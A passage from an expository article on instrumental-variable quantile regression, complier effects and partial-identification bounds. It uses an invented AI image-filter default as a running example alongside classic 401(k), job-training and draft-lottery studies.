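We still need to know whether the equations have only one solution. Two equations in two unknowns can have several solutions if they carry nearly the same information. Chernozhukov and Hansen therefore look at how much each equation changes when each unknown changes slightly. These changes form a two-by-two matrix of densities, where a density is roughly the share of users whose harm lies within one unit of a given level.

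| | Nudge q₀ | Nudge q₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with Z = 0 | Density at q₀ of users without the safeguard | Density at q₁ of users with the safeguard |
| Accounts with Z = 1 | Density at q₀ of users without the safeguard | Density at q₁ of users with the safeguard |

The entries in the two rows are defined the same way but have different values because the instrument changes who has the safeguard. The full-rank condition requires that neither row be a multiple of the other, which rules out other solutions very close to the true one. What Chernozhukov and Hansen call a monotone likelihood ratio condition, together with a mild condition that certain densities are positive, is enough to rule out more distant solutions as well. It requires the ratio of the right-hand entry to the left-hand entry to be larger for Z = 1 than for Z = 0 at every pair of harm levels under consideration, or smaller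 at every pair.

This is usually stronger than the familiar requirement that the instrument changes how many people take the treatment. Near the solution, and with stable ranks, the default has to change use among people close to the percentile in question. A default that changed use among most light users but nobody near the top would help us estimate the effect at the median but not at the 99.9th percentile.

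One-sided noncompliance makes the condition easy to satisfy. If nobody with Z = 0 can have the safeguard, the right-hand entry in the top row is zero, and so is the ratio for Z = 0. The ratio for Z = 1 is larger whenever some users with the safeguard have harm near the level in question. For the same reason, the Z = 0 equation in the invented example gave q₀ on its own, and the other equation then gave q₁.

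A unique solution can still be hard to estimate. Compliers are 80% of users in the example, but only 31% of those near the 99.9th percentile without the filter, so the instrument is much weaker there than its overall effect on use suggests. Chernozhukov and Hansen point out that an instrument may be strong at some quantiles and weak at others. Its strength at a given quantile depends on how closely D and Z move together when people near that quantile get more weight, and a thin tail has few such people.

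Bruneel-Zupanc and Beyhum (2024), in *Identification with possibly invalid IVs*, show that, under rank invariance, two flawed instruments can sometimes replace a valid one. One must be as good as randomly assigned but may affect the outcome directly, like a default-on setting that comes with a misuse warning. The other may be related to users' hidden traits but must have no direct effect on the outcome. The setting a user chose in an earlier version of the product might qualify. The effect of each instrument on current use of the safeguard must also depend on the other instrument.

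### Inverse quantile regression

With real data, the analyst usually wants to adjust for recorded characteristics and can then no longer solve the equations by hand. A common simplification is a linear model, q(τ, d, x) = α(τ)d + β(τ)′x, in which α(τ) is the effect of the safeguard at quantile τ. Even then, searching directly for the best α and β is awkward, because the equations depend on how many users lie above a line. That number jumps as the line moves, so the search can easily stop at a false optimum.

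Inverse quantile regression gets around most of this difficulty by guessing the effect. If we knew the true α(τ) and subtracted it from the harm of everyone who had the safeguard, the instrument would no longer help to predict the τ-th quantile of what remained. The procedure tries many values until it finds the one for which this is true:

1. Choose a grid of candidate effects, a.
2. For each candidate, compute Y − aD for every user.
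3. Run an ordinary quantile regression of Y − aD on X and Z at the chosen τ, and record the coefficient on Z and its estimated variance.
4. Compute W(a), the square of that coefficient divided by its variance. A large value is evidence that the instrument still predicts the quantile, and so against the candidate.
5. Take the candidate with the smallest W(a) as the estimate.

In the invented example there are no characteristics to adjust for, so the coefficient on Z is just the difference between the 99.9th percentiles of the two halves. With unlimited data, the search would go like this:

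| Candidate effect a | Half without the filter | Half that received it, after subtracting aD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0 | 44.7 | −6.3 |
| −10 | 51.0 | 46.1 | −4.9 |
| −25.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 0 |
| −40 | 51.0 | 60.0 | +9.0 |

Subtracting the same number from every user with the filter doesn't require the filter to affect them all equally. The subtraction only has to put the right share of users above the 99.9th percentile, and the best number to subtract at the median could be quite different.

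The grid also provides a confidence set. With one instrument, the analyst keeps every candidate for which W(a) is at most 3.84, the usual 5% cut-off. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that this set remains valid when the instrument is weak, because at the true effect the coefficient on Z is zero whether the default moves most users or hardly any. In large samples, the test therefore rejects the true value only 5% of the time. If the default hardly moves anyone, W(a) stays small for most candidates and the confidence set may cover nearly the whole grid. The conventional interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, can be narrow in the same situation and still miss the true effect.

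That argument relies on large samples, which matters here because an extreme percentile depends on very few users. Another version holds in samples of any size. At the true values of q₀ and q₁, each user independently exceeds his or her mark with a known probability, here 0.001. In a half with 10,000 accounts, the number who do so averages 10 and falls between 4 and 17 in about 97.5% of samples. If we discard every pair (q₀, q₁) that puts either half outside this range, the remaining pairs include the true one about 95% of the time. The calculation is simple with two unknowns but requires much more computation when the model also includes many characteristics.

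Adjusting for characteristics also changes what the percentile means. In an example from Chernozhukov and colleagues, someone at the 10th percentile of savings among people who earn $200,000 may still have saved more than the median person overall. If a developer adjusts for the number of requests, the 99.9th percentile refers to the worst users among those with similar usage, and the worst of the light users may do little harm. To get back to the worst users overall, the analyst estimates the model at many quantiles, uses the results to build a distribution of harm for each set of characteristics, and averages these distributions over all users. The overall effect at a given percentile is the difference between that percentile of the averaged distribution with the safeguard and without it.

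### The application to retirement savings

The best-known application concerns 401(k) plans, tax-favoured retirement accounts offered by American employers, some of whom also contribute. People who like saving are more likely to join a plan and would have saved more anyway, so comparing participants with everyone else overstates the effect of participation. In *The Effects of 401(K) Participation on the Wealth Distribution*, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2004) used eligibility as the instrument. They argued that, among people with similar incomes, whether an employer offers a plan is unrelated to the taste for saving. This is less secure than random assignment, since keen savers may look for employers with good plans.

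The structure is almost the same as in the invented example. Only workers whose employer offers a plan can join one, so noncompliance is one-sided. Of the 9,915 households in the data, 37.1% were eligible and 26.2% participated, according to *Double Machine Learning with 401(k) Data*. So about 70% of eligible households joined, and the rest were never-takers.

The study found that participation raised net financial assets across the whole distribution. Stata's *IV quantile regression*, a guide to the software's commands for these methods, re-estimates the effects with nearly the same sample. Among households with similar characteristics, it estimates that participation raised the 10th percentile by $3,192, the median by $5,313 and the 90th percentile by $15,525. Tests rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same at all quantiles. For the median, the conventional 95% interval runs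 from $4,190 to $6,437. The interval that allows for a weak instrument runs from $3,684 to $7,305, which is about 60% wider but still entirely above zero.

These estimates come from a linear model. Wüthrich applied the closed-form method to similar data and found that the effect varied considerably more across the distribution, so the linear model can hide some of the differences that quantile methods are meant to find.

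The choice of outcome also mattered. Hansen's doctoral thesis, *Inference in linear panel data models with serial correlation*, which includes the 401(k) study, reports that the gains in the lower tail seemed to be entirely new wealth. In the upper tail, there were signs that some of the gains came from money households had moved out of other forms of wealth, much as a user might take a refused request to a competitor.

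The study is an encouraging precedent for using the method on safeguards, but much less encouraging for using it in the tail. Its results go up to the 90th percentile, which about a thousand households exceed, while only about ten exceed the 99.9th.

Chernozhukov and Hansen also explain how their key condition, rank similarity, could fail in this application. Some employers match part of what a worker puts into a plan, and the match rate varies between firms. Suppose that without a plan, a worker's rank in wealth depends only on the taste for saving, V, and that with a plan, it depends on V + M, where M reflects the employer's match. Two workers with the same V have the same rank if neither participates, but if both do, the one with the more generous employer ranks higher. For a given V, U0 is a single number while U1 varies with M, so their distributions differ and rank similarity fails.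 A filter that caught abuse in English much better than in Hindi could cause the same problem, since with the filter on, a user's rank would depend on language as well as intent.

Chernozhukov and Hansen think the condition may still hold, at least approximately, if match rates vary little compared with people's taste for saving, or if recorded characteristics account for most of the variation. It might also hold if people save towards a fixed target, in which case a generous match would lead them to put in less of their own money. These arguments are reasonable, but each is a claim about savers or employers that has to come from outside the model.

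As a check, they also estimated the effects with the complier approach, which doesn't assume rank similarity. The results were similar, with differences that were small relative to the sampling error. This is reassuring about the estimates for households that joined when they could, but much less so for the three in ten eligible households that stayed out, because the complier approach doesn't cover them.

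## The complier view: measure only the users whom the instrument moves

The 401(k) data don't show what a retirement plan would have done for the eligible households that stayed out. Analysts who take the complier approach therefore estimate the local quantile treatment effect, which is the effect at each percentile among compliers only. They don't have to assume rank similarity, which helps when people's positions may change a lot. *Local quantile treatment effects* (Melly and Wüthrich, 2016) gives the example of philosophy professors, the best of whom are unlikely to also be the best bricklayers.

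Abadie, Angrist and Imbens (2002), in *Instrumental Variables Estimates of the Effect of Subsidized Training on the Quantiles*, instead restrict how people choose treatment. The instrument must move some people into treatment and create no defiers. It must also be unrelated to people's types as well as to their potential outcomes, which is a little more than IVQR requires.

Under these assumptions, the coin toss determines whether a complier has the safeguard, so comparing compliers with and without it is as good as a randomised experiment. But we can't tell from the log who the compliers are.

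### Finding the compliers by subtraction

Imbens and Rubin (1997), in *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variables Models*, showed that we can recover the compliers' two outcome distributions without identifying a single complier. With no defiers, the log sorts users into four groups:

| | Safeguard off (D = 0) | Safeguard on (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | Compliers and never-takers | Always-takers |
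| Z = 1 | Never-takers | Compliers and always-takers |

Never-takers are equally common and equally harmful in both rows, because a coin toss decided who went where. Subtracting the lower left group from the upper left one therefore leaves the compliers without the safeguard. The same subtraction on the right, in the other direction, leaves the compliers with it. Writing π for the share of compliers, which is P(D = 1 | Z = 1) − P(D = 1 | Z = 0), we get

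P(Y0 > y | complier) = [P(Y > y, D = 0 | Z = 0) − P(Y > y, D = 0 | Z = 1)] / π

P(Y1 > y | complier) = [P(Y > y, D = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y > y, D = 1 | Z = 0)] / π.

Suppose each half of the invented example has a million accounts. In the first half, which has no filter, 2,600 accounts exceed a harm level of 31.6. In the second half, 1,800 accounts have switched the filter off and exceed 31.6. The difference of 800 must be compliers. There are 800,000 compliers, so one in a thousand of them exceeds 31.6 without the filter. With the filter on, 800 accounts exceed 15.8, and all of them are compliers because nobody in the first half can have the filter. The compliers' 99.9th percentile therefore falls from 31.6 to 15.8, an effect of −15.8.

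In real samples, noise can make the estimated share of compliers above y rise as y rises, which is impossible for the true share. Analysts then have to reorder the estimates before reading off percentiles. Imbens and Rubin found a worse problem in a study of how high-school education affects earnings, where the standard instrumental-variable estimate implied negative numbers of compliers over a substantial range of earnings. The estimate changed considerably once they ruled these out.

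A negative number can also mean that an assumption is false. Suppose the filter annoys some never-takers so much that, after switching it off, they make more abusive images than they otherwise would have. The half that received the filter might then have more very harmful accounts with the filter off than the other half, where every account has it off. Sampling error aside, that can't happen if the default affects harm only through the filter. But Melly and Wüthrich explain that data can pass this check even when an assumption is false, however large the sample.

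Abadie and colleagues use weights to do the subtraction, which lets them adjust for recorded characteristics. With a fair coin toss and one-sided noncompliance, accounts that switched the filter off get a weight of −1 and all others get 1, so never-takers in the two halves cancel out on average. With negative weights, the search for an estimate can stop at a false optimum. The researchers therefore replace each weight with the probability that a person with that outcome, treatment and characteristics is a complier. In the invented example, this probability is 1 for any account with the filter on and about 0.18 for a very harmful account with it off.

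The resulting estimates compare people who share the same characteristics. Frölich and Melly (2013), in *Unconditional Quantile Treatment Effects Under Endogeneity*, use different weights to estimate the effect on the percentiles of compliers as a whole, without assuming a linear model. Adjusting for a predictor of harm, such as past violations, can then make the estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

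### The effect on users who keep the safeguard

Because one-sided noncompliance rules out always-takers, everyone who has the filter on is a complier. The estimate of −15.8 is therefore the effect on users who left the filter on, whom the developer can identify in the log.

Abadie and colleagues studied a very similar case. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) paid for training for disadvantaged Americans, and a large trial randomly chose who was offered it. About 60% of those offered training took it up, and fewer than 2% of the control group enrolled anyway.

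For men, the method changed the estimates most, proportionally, at the bottom of the earnings distribution. In ordinary quantile regression, the estimated effect of training on the 15th percentile of 30-month earnings was $1,187, or 136%. The complier estimate was $121, or 5%, with a standard error of $475. At the 85th percentile, the two estimates were $4,806 and $3,378. The difference at the bottom seems to arise because men with very low potential earnings rarely enrolled. Without training, the 15th percentile would have been $1,368 among the men who trained, compared with $142 among those who did not.

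The estimates for women changed less. Training raised the 15th percentile of their earnings by 35% and the 85th by 7%, so the proportional gain was largest for low earners. The men's results are a more useful precedent for safeguards because both the self-selection and the error from ignoring it were concentrated in one tail.

### Are compliers the right people to study?

Some economists think the complier approach estimates an effect nobody wanted to know. Angus Deaton compared researchers who use it to people who look for something only where the light is good. He thought the researchers were worse, because they control the light but "choose to let it fall where it may". In *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, Heckman and Urzua (2010) appeal to what they call Marschak's Maxim, that researchers should choose an estimator for its ability to answer a well-posed economic question with as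 few assumptions as possible. On this view, the analyst should start from the decision at hand, and the effect on people who happened to respond to an instrument may be irrelevant to it.

Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, replies to both criticisms. (LATE stands for local average treatment effect, the average effect among compliers.) He concedes that compliers are often not the group researchers set out to study. His main example is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which economists have used as an instrument for military service. Its compliers are men who served only because of their lottery number. They are the right group for studying how to compensate men for being drafted, but probably not for studying what a more universal draft would do.

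The lottery data lack information needed to answer that second question, and no estimator can supply it. Imbens asks the reader to suppose that medical exemption was the only way for a drafted man to avoid service. The never-takers would then be men in poor health, and since none of them served, the data don't show how service would have affected their earnings. Imbens would report the complier effect first and then, separately, any range or estimate for the whole population, with the extra assumptions behind it.

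He also argues that a range alone can leave out something important. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial are compliers, and we can learn from the data only that the drug's average effect on survival across all patients is between −25 and +25 percentage points. The drug may have lowered compliers' survival by 12.5 points or raised it by 12.5. We can learn which from the trial, and a health authority would surely want to know.

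I find Imbens's reply convincing as a rule for reporting results, but which group matters for a safeguard depends on who suffers the harm. If a filter protects users from bad medical advice, compliers include everyone who never opens the settings menu, and the developer has good reason to care about the worst-affected among them. If the filter is meant to stop people from making abusive images of others, the most concerning users are likely to be those who turn it off. In the invented example, even a precise estimate of −15.8 does not cover the never-takers, who are the more harmful group.

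The developer has some control over which users the experiment measures, because who counts as a complier depends on the instrument. A filter with its off switch three menus deep will have more compliers than one with the switch on the main screen. The extra compliers are people who would have turned the filter off if that had been easy. Running both experiments would show whether the filter works as well on these more reluctant users. This fits Imbens's view that several studies of different groups can guide a decision that none of them could settle alone. But the most determined users would still find the switch, so neither experiment would show how well the filter works on them.

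### The effect of the default itself

A developer deciding whether to ship the filter switched on, with users free to turn it off, needs to know the effect of the default and may not need to know the effect of the filter itself. Comparing all users in one random half with all users in the other, whatever setting they ended up using, gives the effect of the default, which medical researchers call the intention-to-treat effect.

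In the invented example, the share of accounts above a high level y is 2.6/y² in the half without the filter. In the half that received it, compliers contribute 0.8/(2y)² = 0.2/y² and never-takers contribute 1.8/y², for a total of 2.0/y². The default therefore lowers the whole population's 99.9th percentile from 51.0 to 44.7, an effect of −6.3.

This estimate requires far fewer assumptions than the other two. It doesn't depend on rank similarity, and defiers aren't a problem, because whatever they do in response to the default is part of the default's effect. It doesn't need the exclusion restriction either. If the version with the filter also displays a warning that deters some users, the estimate correctly includes the warning's effect, as long as the developer ships the warning with the filter.

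The complier view still requires random assignment and users who don't affect one another. Melly and Wüthrich note that methods that assume no such interaction suit small-scale interventions. A trial on a few accounts could therefore overstate the benefit of a full launch, when many more people would look for workarounds and share them. The estimate also applies only to the switch as tested, since making it easier to find would change how many people use it.

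For averages, dividing the effect of an offer by the increase it causes in the share of people treated gives the treatment's average effect on compliers. In the training trial, the offer raised men's average earnings by $1,116 and the share who trained by 61 percentage points, which gives an average effect of $1,830 on compliers. The same division fails for percentiles. Dividing the offer's effect of −6.3 by the 80% of users who are compliers gives −7.9, which is only half the true complier effect of −15.8.

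The division does work for the share of users above a fixed level of harm. At any high level y, the default lowers this share by 0.6/y², and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.75/y², exactly the fall among compliers. This is why Imbens and Rubin's method first recovers the two distributions and then takes percentiles.

### What IVQR borrows from compliers

At the 99.9th percentile, IVQR gives an effect of −25.5 for all users and the complier approach gives −15.8 for compliers. Wüthrich (2020), in *A Comparison of Two Quantile Models With Endogeneity*, proves that both numbers come from the same source. The IVQR estimate at one percentile is always the complier effect at some other percentile:

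IVQR effect at τ = complier effect at τ′, where τ′ = P(Y0 ≤ q₀(τ) | complier).

Here q₀(τ) is the IVQR estimate of the τ-th quantile of harm without the filter, and τ′ is the share of compliers at or below that level of harm. In the example, q₀(0.999) is 51.0, which only one complier in 2,600 exceeds without the filter. The filter halves the harm at that point, from 51.0 to 25.5, and this is the IVQR estimate of the effect for everybody.

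| Group | 99.9th percentile without the filter | Compliers above that level without the filter | Estimated effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 31.6 | 1 in 1,000 | −15.8 |
| All users | 51.0 | 1 in 2,600 | −25.5 |
| Never-takers | 94.9 | 1 in 9,000 | −47.4 |

A second theorem covers the never-takers' row, which IVQR fills in by matching never-takers to compliers who do the same amount of harm without the filter. For always-takers, it matches on harm with the filter and predicts harm without it. The matching doesn't account for people's reasons for doing harm. Someone who makes 95 abusive images a month without the filter but would leave it on may be quite different from someone who makes 95 and switches it off, but IVQR predicts the same result for both.

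Neither theorem assumes rank similarity. We need that assumption only to believe that the borrowed effect is correct. Both theorems describe what IVQR computes when the complier approach's assumptions hold, harm is continuous, and every group's harm covers the same range. The range condition matters in practice because if no complier made more than 60 images a month, we could not borrow an effect for a never-taker who made 95.

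If the filter reduces compliers' harm at every percentile, the IVQR estimate will therefore also show a reduction at every percentile. If the effect on compliers is the same at every percentile, the two methods agree exactly. But these guarantees apply only to compliers. If the filter provoked never-takers into doing more harm, the IVQR estimate would still show a benefit for them.

With defiers, the subtraction gives a weighted difference between compliers and defiers rather than isolating the compliers. Wüthrich shows that IVQR then uses this weighted difference in the same way. IVQR is still correct if rank similarity holds, but the complier estimate no longer describes compliers alone.

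The theorems also weaken a common check on rank similarity, which is to see whether the two methods give similar results, as Chernozhukov and Hansen found in their 401(k) study. Wüthrich points out that such agreement does not support rank similarity. The estimates will be close whenever most people are compliers, the groups have similar outcomes, or the effect varies little, and none of these conditions shows how never-takers would respond. With an instrument that takes only two values, no comparison of this kind can test rank similarity.

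### Job training and the draft lottery

Wüthrich applied the theorems to the JTPA trial and the draft lottery, which have very different shares of compliers. After he dropped the few men who trained without an offer, the JTPA sample had 5,083 men, 62% of them compliers and 38% never-takers. The two methods gave very similar estimates, rising from around zero at the bottom of the earnings distribution to over $4,000 near the top. The average effect on compliers was $1,716. IVQR imputed an average effect of $1,275 for never-takers, giving an average of $1,550 for all men.

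Rank similarity probably fails in these data. It requires a single underlying ability to determine earnings both with and without training, apart from unsystematic variation. A statistical test on a similar dataset had already rejected it. Wüthrich still considers IVQR relatively robust here because it has to fill in outcomes for only 38% of the men.

In the lottery data, on 11,637 white men born between 1950 and 1953, 12% were compliers, 71% were never-takers and 18% were always-takers (the figures are rounded). Both methods gave estimates in which service greatly reduced earnings at the bottom of the distribution and raised them slightly near the top, but the sizes differed substantially over the lower three-quarters of it. A formal test for any difference was borderline, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.13 for its two versions. On average, service reduced compliers' earnings by $1,278 a year,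 and IVQR predicted a loss of $1,401 for never-takers. If the never-takers were mostly men in poor health, as in Imbens's illustration, that prediction is for men the army would not have taken. The lottery may also have affected earnings other than through service, since some men enrolled in college to avoid the draft, and that would undermine both methods.

Wüthrich advises reporting the share of each type, because the potential for error in IVQR grows with the share of people whose outcomes it has to fill in. For a safeguard, the overall shares can be falsely reassuring. Compliers are a larger majority in the invented example than in the training trial, but never-takers make up most of the example's upper tail. If the filter did nothing for never-takers, turning it on for everyone would leave about 3.1 users in a thousand above a harm level of 25.5, instead of the one in a thousand that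 IVQR predicts. The same error would barely change the middle of the distribution.

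## The bounds view: report a range instead of a number

A developer who wants to make the filter compulsory needs to know how it would affect never-takers. The complier approach leaves them out, and IVQR predicts their response from people who chose differently. The bounds approach, which econometricians call partial identification, reports every effect that is consistent with the data and some defensible assumptions.

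Charles Manski has argued for this approach since about 1990. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) starts from his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that conclusions become less believable as an analyst assumes more. He argues that economists who build full models of behaviour get exact answers from assumptions that few people believe. In his view, those who study compliers use more credible assumptions but change the question, and so "sacrifice relevance for certitude". The second criticism is strongest when the decision is about never-takers, as it is here.

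### Why the weakest bounds fail in the tail

Labour economists have a similar problem with wages, because they see the pay of people who work but not what everyone else could have earned. Blundell, Gosling and colleagues (2004), in *Changes in the Distribution of Male and Female Wages*, build on Manski's solution, which is to let the missing part take every possible value. For the filter, this means splitting users into the two types:

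P(Y1 > y) = 0.8 × 1/(2y)² + 0.2 × (share of never-takers who would exceed y with the filter on).

The unknown share must lie between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the 99.9th percentile with the filter on for everyone is 14.1. If it is 1, 20% of all users exceed y, however large y is, so the percentile has no upper limit. The half without the filter gives the percentile with the filter off, which is exactly 51.0, so the effect could be anything from −36.9 upwards. If the product allowed at most 3,000 images a month, 3,000 would be a valid upper limit for the percentile, but too high to be useful.

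A percentile has an upper limit only if we observe the outcome for at least that share of people. With 80% compliers, only percentiles up to the 80th have upper limits. An upper limit on the 99.9th percentile would require that at most one user in a thousand be a never-taker.

Blundell and colleagues had the same difficulty in a milder form. Employment among British men aged 22 to 59 fell from 93% in 1978 to 83% in 2000, so by 2000 the bounds had no upper limit for the top sixth of the wage distribution. The bounds were still informative about how men's wages grow with age, but not about changes in the pay gaps between men and women or between education groups. With further assumptions from economic theory, the researchers could conclude that wages at the upper quartile had grown by at least 25 percentage points more than wages at the lower quartile. These results concern the middle of the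 distribution, but a safeguard study needs results for the far end.

### Assuming that the safeguard never raises harm

The natural assumption to add is that no user does more harm with the safeguard than without it (Y1 ≤ Y0 for every user). Manski (1997) introduced assumptions of this kind in *Monotone Treatment Response*. They do not restrict how people choose their treatment or how one person's response compares with another's.

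The assumption supplies the missing upper limit because we observe never-takers without the filter. It implies that at most 9/y² of them would exceed y with the filter on. The share of all users above y is then at most 0.2/y² + 1.8/y² = 2.0/y², and setting this equal to 0.001 gives y = 44.7. The 99.9th percentile with a compulsory filter therefore lies between 14.1 and 44.7, and the effect lies between −36.9 and −6.3.

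The −6.3 end of the range is the effect of the default. It assumes the filter does nothing for never-takers, so making it compulsory has the same benefit as the default. The other end assumes the filter would keep every never-taker below 14.1.

This range depends heavily on having a random half of accounts without the filter. If every account had received the filter, the log would contain Y0 only for never-takers, and compliers' harm without the filter could be arbitrarily high. The range for the effect would then include zero and every negative value, so the developer would learn only what the assumption already implied.

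*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) combines monotone response with an assumption about who selects the treatment. For the filter, one version of that assumption is that never-takers would do at least as much harm as compliers if both groups had it on. This seems plausible for people who switch off an abuse filter, but it only raises the lower limit on the percentile from 14.1 to 15.8 and leaves the upper limit, which matters more for safety, at 44.7.

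A second experiment would narrow the range more. Suppose a third random group of accounts gets the filter with its switch buried in the menus, half the never-takers don't find the switch, and the filter halves their harm too. The 99.9th percentile of observed harm in this group is 36.4. Because nobody's harm with the filter can exceed their harm without it, 36.4 is also an upper limit on that percentile under a compulsory filter. The lower limit rises to 20.6, and the range for the effect shrinks to between −30.4 and −14.6, about half its previous width.

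The true value must lie within the limits from every group, so the analyst keeps the tightest ones. *Intersection Bounds* (2009) develops methods for estimating such limits. Manski and Pepper explain that the tightest of several noisy estimates is often tight by luck, so the estimated range tends to be narrower than the true one. If a lower limit is above an upper limit by more than noise can explain, at least one assumption is false. Blundell and colleagues use this as a test, though a false assumption can still pass it.

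### When a safeguard could raise harm

The assumption can fail because users can react to a safeguard. Some users may take the filter's refusal as a challenge, like the twenty annoyed users in the first section. A programmer who trusts a classifier to catch dangerous commands may give a coding agent riskier work and stop watching it. The assumption can also appear to fail when it actually holds, if the log counts blocked requests as harm.

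Experiments can't rule out such reactions. Kallus's *What's the Harm?* gives the example of a test in which half the users click on a page in both its old and its new version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop clicking and every non-clicker start. In the invented example, 1,000 in a million compliers exceed a harm level of 31.6 without the filter, and 250 in a million do with it. The filter could have pushed all of those 250 above that level or none of them, so we can only say that it pushed at most 250 in a million over it.

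The upper limit of 44.7 requires only that the share of never-takers above 44.7 be no larger with the filter than without it. The assumption can fail for a few users who respond to the filter with more abuse, as long as at least as many users drop below 44.7 as rise above it.

We can also ask how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. If the filter raised every never-taker's harm by 15%, a compulsory filter would still lower the 99.9th percentile, from 51.0 to 50.8. If it raised their harm by 20%, the percentile would rise to 52.8. So compulsion helps only if it increases never-takers' harm modestly or not at all, and a developer who expects a larger increase shouldn't assume that it helps.

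### Choosing a policy from a range

A range doesn't settle whether to make the filter compulsory, and critics of bounds often complain about this. In response, Manski proposes choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's result and the best result the developer could have achieved.

With an optional filter, 10 in 10,000 users exceed a harm level of 44.7. With a compulsory one, between 1 and 10 in 10,000 do, if the filter never raises harm. If the developer considers the false alarms and lost customers from compulsion as bad as 3 more users in 10,000 exceeding that level, compulsion gives a net gain of 6 at best and a net loss of 3 at worst. The maximum regret is therefore 3 for making the filter compulsory and 6 for leaving it optional.

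Manski shows that a mixture does better still. If the developer makes the filter compulsory for a random two-thirds of accounts, the maximum regret is 2, because neither possible mistake affects everybody. A planner who looked only at the worst absolute outcome would leave the filter optional, because the worst case under compulsion is 10 users plus the cost of 3.

Manski's reasoning works well for treatments that stay with the person who receives them, but less well for an abuse filter, because a determined user could open new accounts until one let them switch the filter off.

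### Keeping the order of groups

The range from −36.9 to −6.3 is wide, and assuming rank similarity reduces it to the single IVQR estimate of −25.5. In *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables*, Sukjin Han and Haiqing Xu look for an assumption weaker than rank similarity but stronger than those behind the range.

They first show that rank similarity preserves comparisons between groups. One group counts as more harmful than another if, for every level of harm, at least as large a share of it exceeds that level. Under rank similarity, never-takers are more harmful than compliers with the filter if and only if they are more harmful without it. The same is true of any two groups made by mixing types of users, and of more precise comparisons, such as "never-takers are at most nine times as likely as compliers to exceed any given level". Under a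 further technical condition, preserving all such comparisons in both directions is equivalent to rank similarity.

Han and Xu then require only one direction. Which direction is reasonable depends on whether luck plays a larger part in people's ranks with the treatment or without it:

- If ranks are noisier without the treatment, comparisons that hold with it also hold without it. Han and Xu suggest vaccination, which protects people from health shocks that would otherwise scatter them. This version gives bounds for people who have the treatment.
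- If ranks are noisier with the treatment, comparisons that hold without it also hold with it. Their example is a risky clinical trial with unpredictable side effects. This version gives bounds for people who don't have the treatment.

A filter that catches harm unevenly fits the clinical-trial version of the condition, because a user's rank with the filter on also depends on whether the filter recognises that user's language or style of image. That version is convenient because the people without the treatment include the never-takers. An approval step that prevents a coding agent's random disasters would be closer to the vaccine version, which would add nothing here. With one-sided noncompliance, everyone who has the treatment is a complier, and we already know the compliers' outcome distributions with and without it.

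Suppose that without the filter, never-takers are between one and nine times as likely as compliers to exceed any given level of harm. We must also assume that this range holds with the filter on. We know that 1/(2y)² of compliers exceed harm level y with the filter on, so the share of never-takers who would do so is between one and nine times that. The 99.9th percentile of harm for all users is then between 15.8 and 25.5.

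In general, the analyst looks for numbers a and b such that

share of never-takers above y ≤ a + b × share of compliers above y

at every level y without the filter. The same inequality must then hold with the filter, where it limits the never-takers' harm. Among all the pairs that qualify, the analyst wants the one that gives the lowest limit at the level of interest, which in the example is a = 0 and b = 9. This is a linear programme, because a and b enter only through sums and multiples, but it has a constraint for every level of harm. Reversing the inequality gives the other limit.

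| Assumption, in addition to a valid instrument | 99.9th percentile with the filter on for everyone | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 or more | −36.9 or higher, with no upper limit |
| The filter never raises harm | 14.1 to 44.7 | −36.9 to −6.3 |
| The filter never raises harm, and never-takers stay at least as harmful as compliers | 15.8 to 44.7 | −35.2 to −6.3 |
| Comparisons between groups without the filter still hold with it | 15.8 to 25.5 | −35.2 to −25.5 |
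| Rank similarity | 25.5 | −25.5 |

The IVQR estimate is the pessimistic end of the range in the fourth row. If the filter adds luck, some compliers reach the top by luck, so never-takers make up a smaller share of the worst users than before. IVQR assumes this share stays the same, so it understates the filter's benefit.

That conclusion holds only if the luck is unrelated to users' types once we know their ranks without the filter. The condition fails if the people who switch a filter off are also the best at evading it. Never-takers who evaded the filter completely would be 36 times as likely as compliers to exceed a high level of harm, far more than the nine times the condition allows. The fourth row therefore excludes the case that should worry a developer most, and with only two defaults we can't tell from the data whether excluding it is right.

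More versions of the default would help narrow the bounds, since each one splits compliers into smaller groups, from those who accept the filter readily to those who accept it only when the switch is hard to find. In Han and Xu's simulations, the bounds narrowed as the number of instrument values rose from two to five. They tested the estimator on samples of up to 4,000, but solved the programme directly only between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because their stability condition came close to failing outside that range. The method therefore needs more work before anyone uses it at the 99.9th percentile.

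### What ties do to the IVQR equation

Even with rank similarity, we may get a range if many users do exactly the same amount of harm, because someone whose harm equals the τ-th quantile may then have a rank above or below τ. In place of the IVQR equation we have a pair of inequalities, which follow from a more general result in Chernozhukov and colleagues:

P(Y < q(τ, D) | Z) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ q(τ, D) | Z).

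The gap between the two sides is the share of users tied exactly at the quantile. Statisticians call such conditions moment inequalities, and existing methods can build a confidence set from every pair of quantiles that the data don't reject.

Suppose that 95.8% of users would do no harm without a filter, as in the Grok sample, and that 20% are never-takers. The 95th percentile of harm without the filter is then zero, and nearly all the never-takers are tied at zero. The inequalities at that percentile allow any value for the 95th percentile with the filter, because the tied never-takers can count as either above or below the cutoff. The analyst has to use the inequalities at other percentiles to narrow the range.

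At high percentiles, the ties at zero hardly matter, because those users fall below the percentile however the ties are broken. In the invented example, if harm is a whole number of images, about 4 users in 100,000 make exactly 51 images without the filter, while 100 in 100,000 are above the 99.9th percentile. With so few ties, the inequalities still determine the effect to within an image or two. Sampling error in such small counts is a much bigger problem.

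Marx (2020), in *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model*, handles ties by adding the complier approach's assumptions to rank similarity. He uses compliers to map outcomes without treatment to outcomes with it. When outcomes are continuous, each maps to a single value, but a tied outcome may map to an interval. If a filter lowers compliers' harm at every percentile, zero harm without the filter maps to zero harm with it, so ties at zero don't make never-takers' harm harder to predict.

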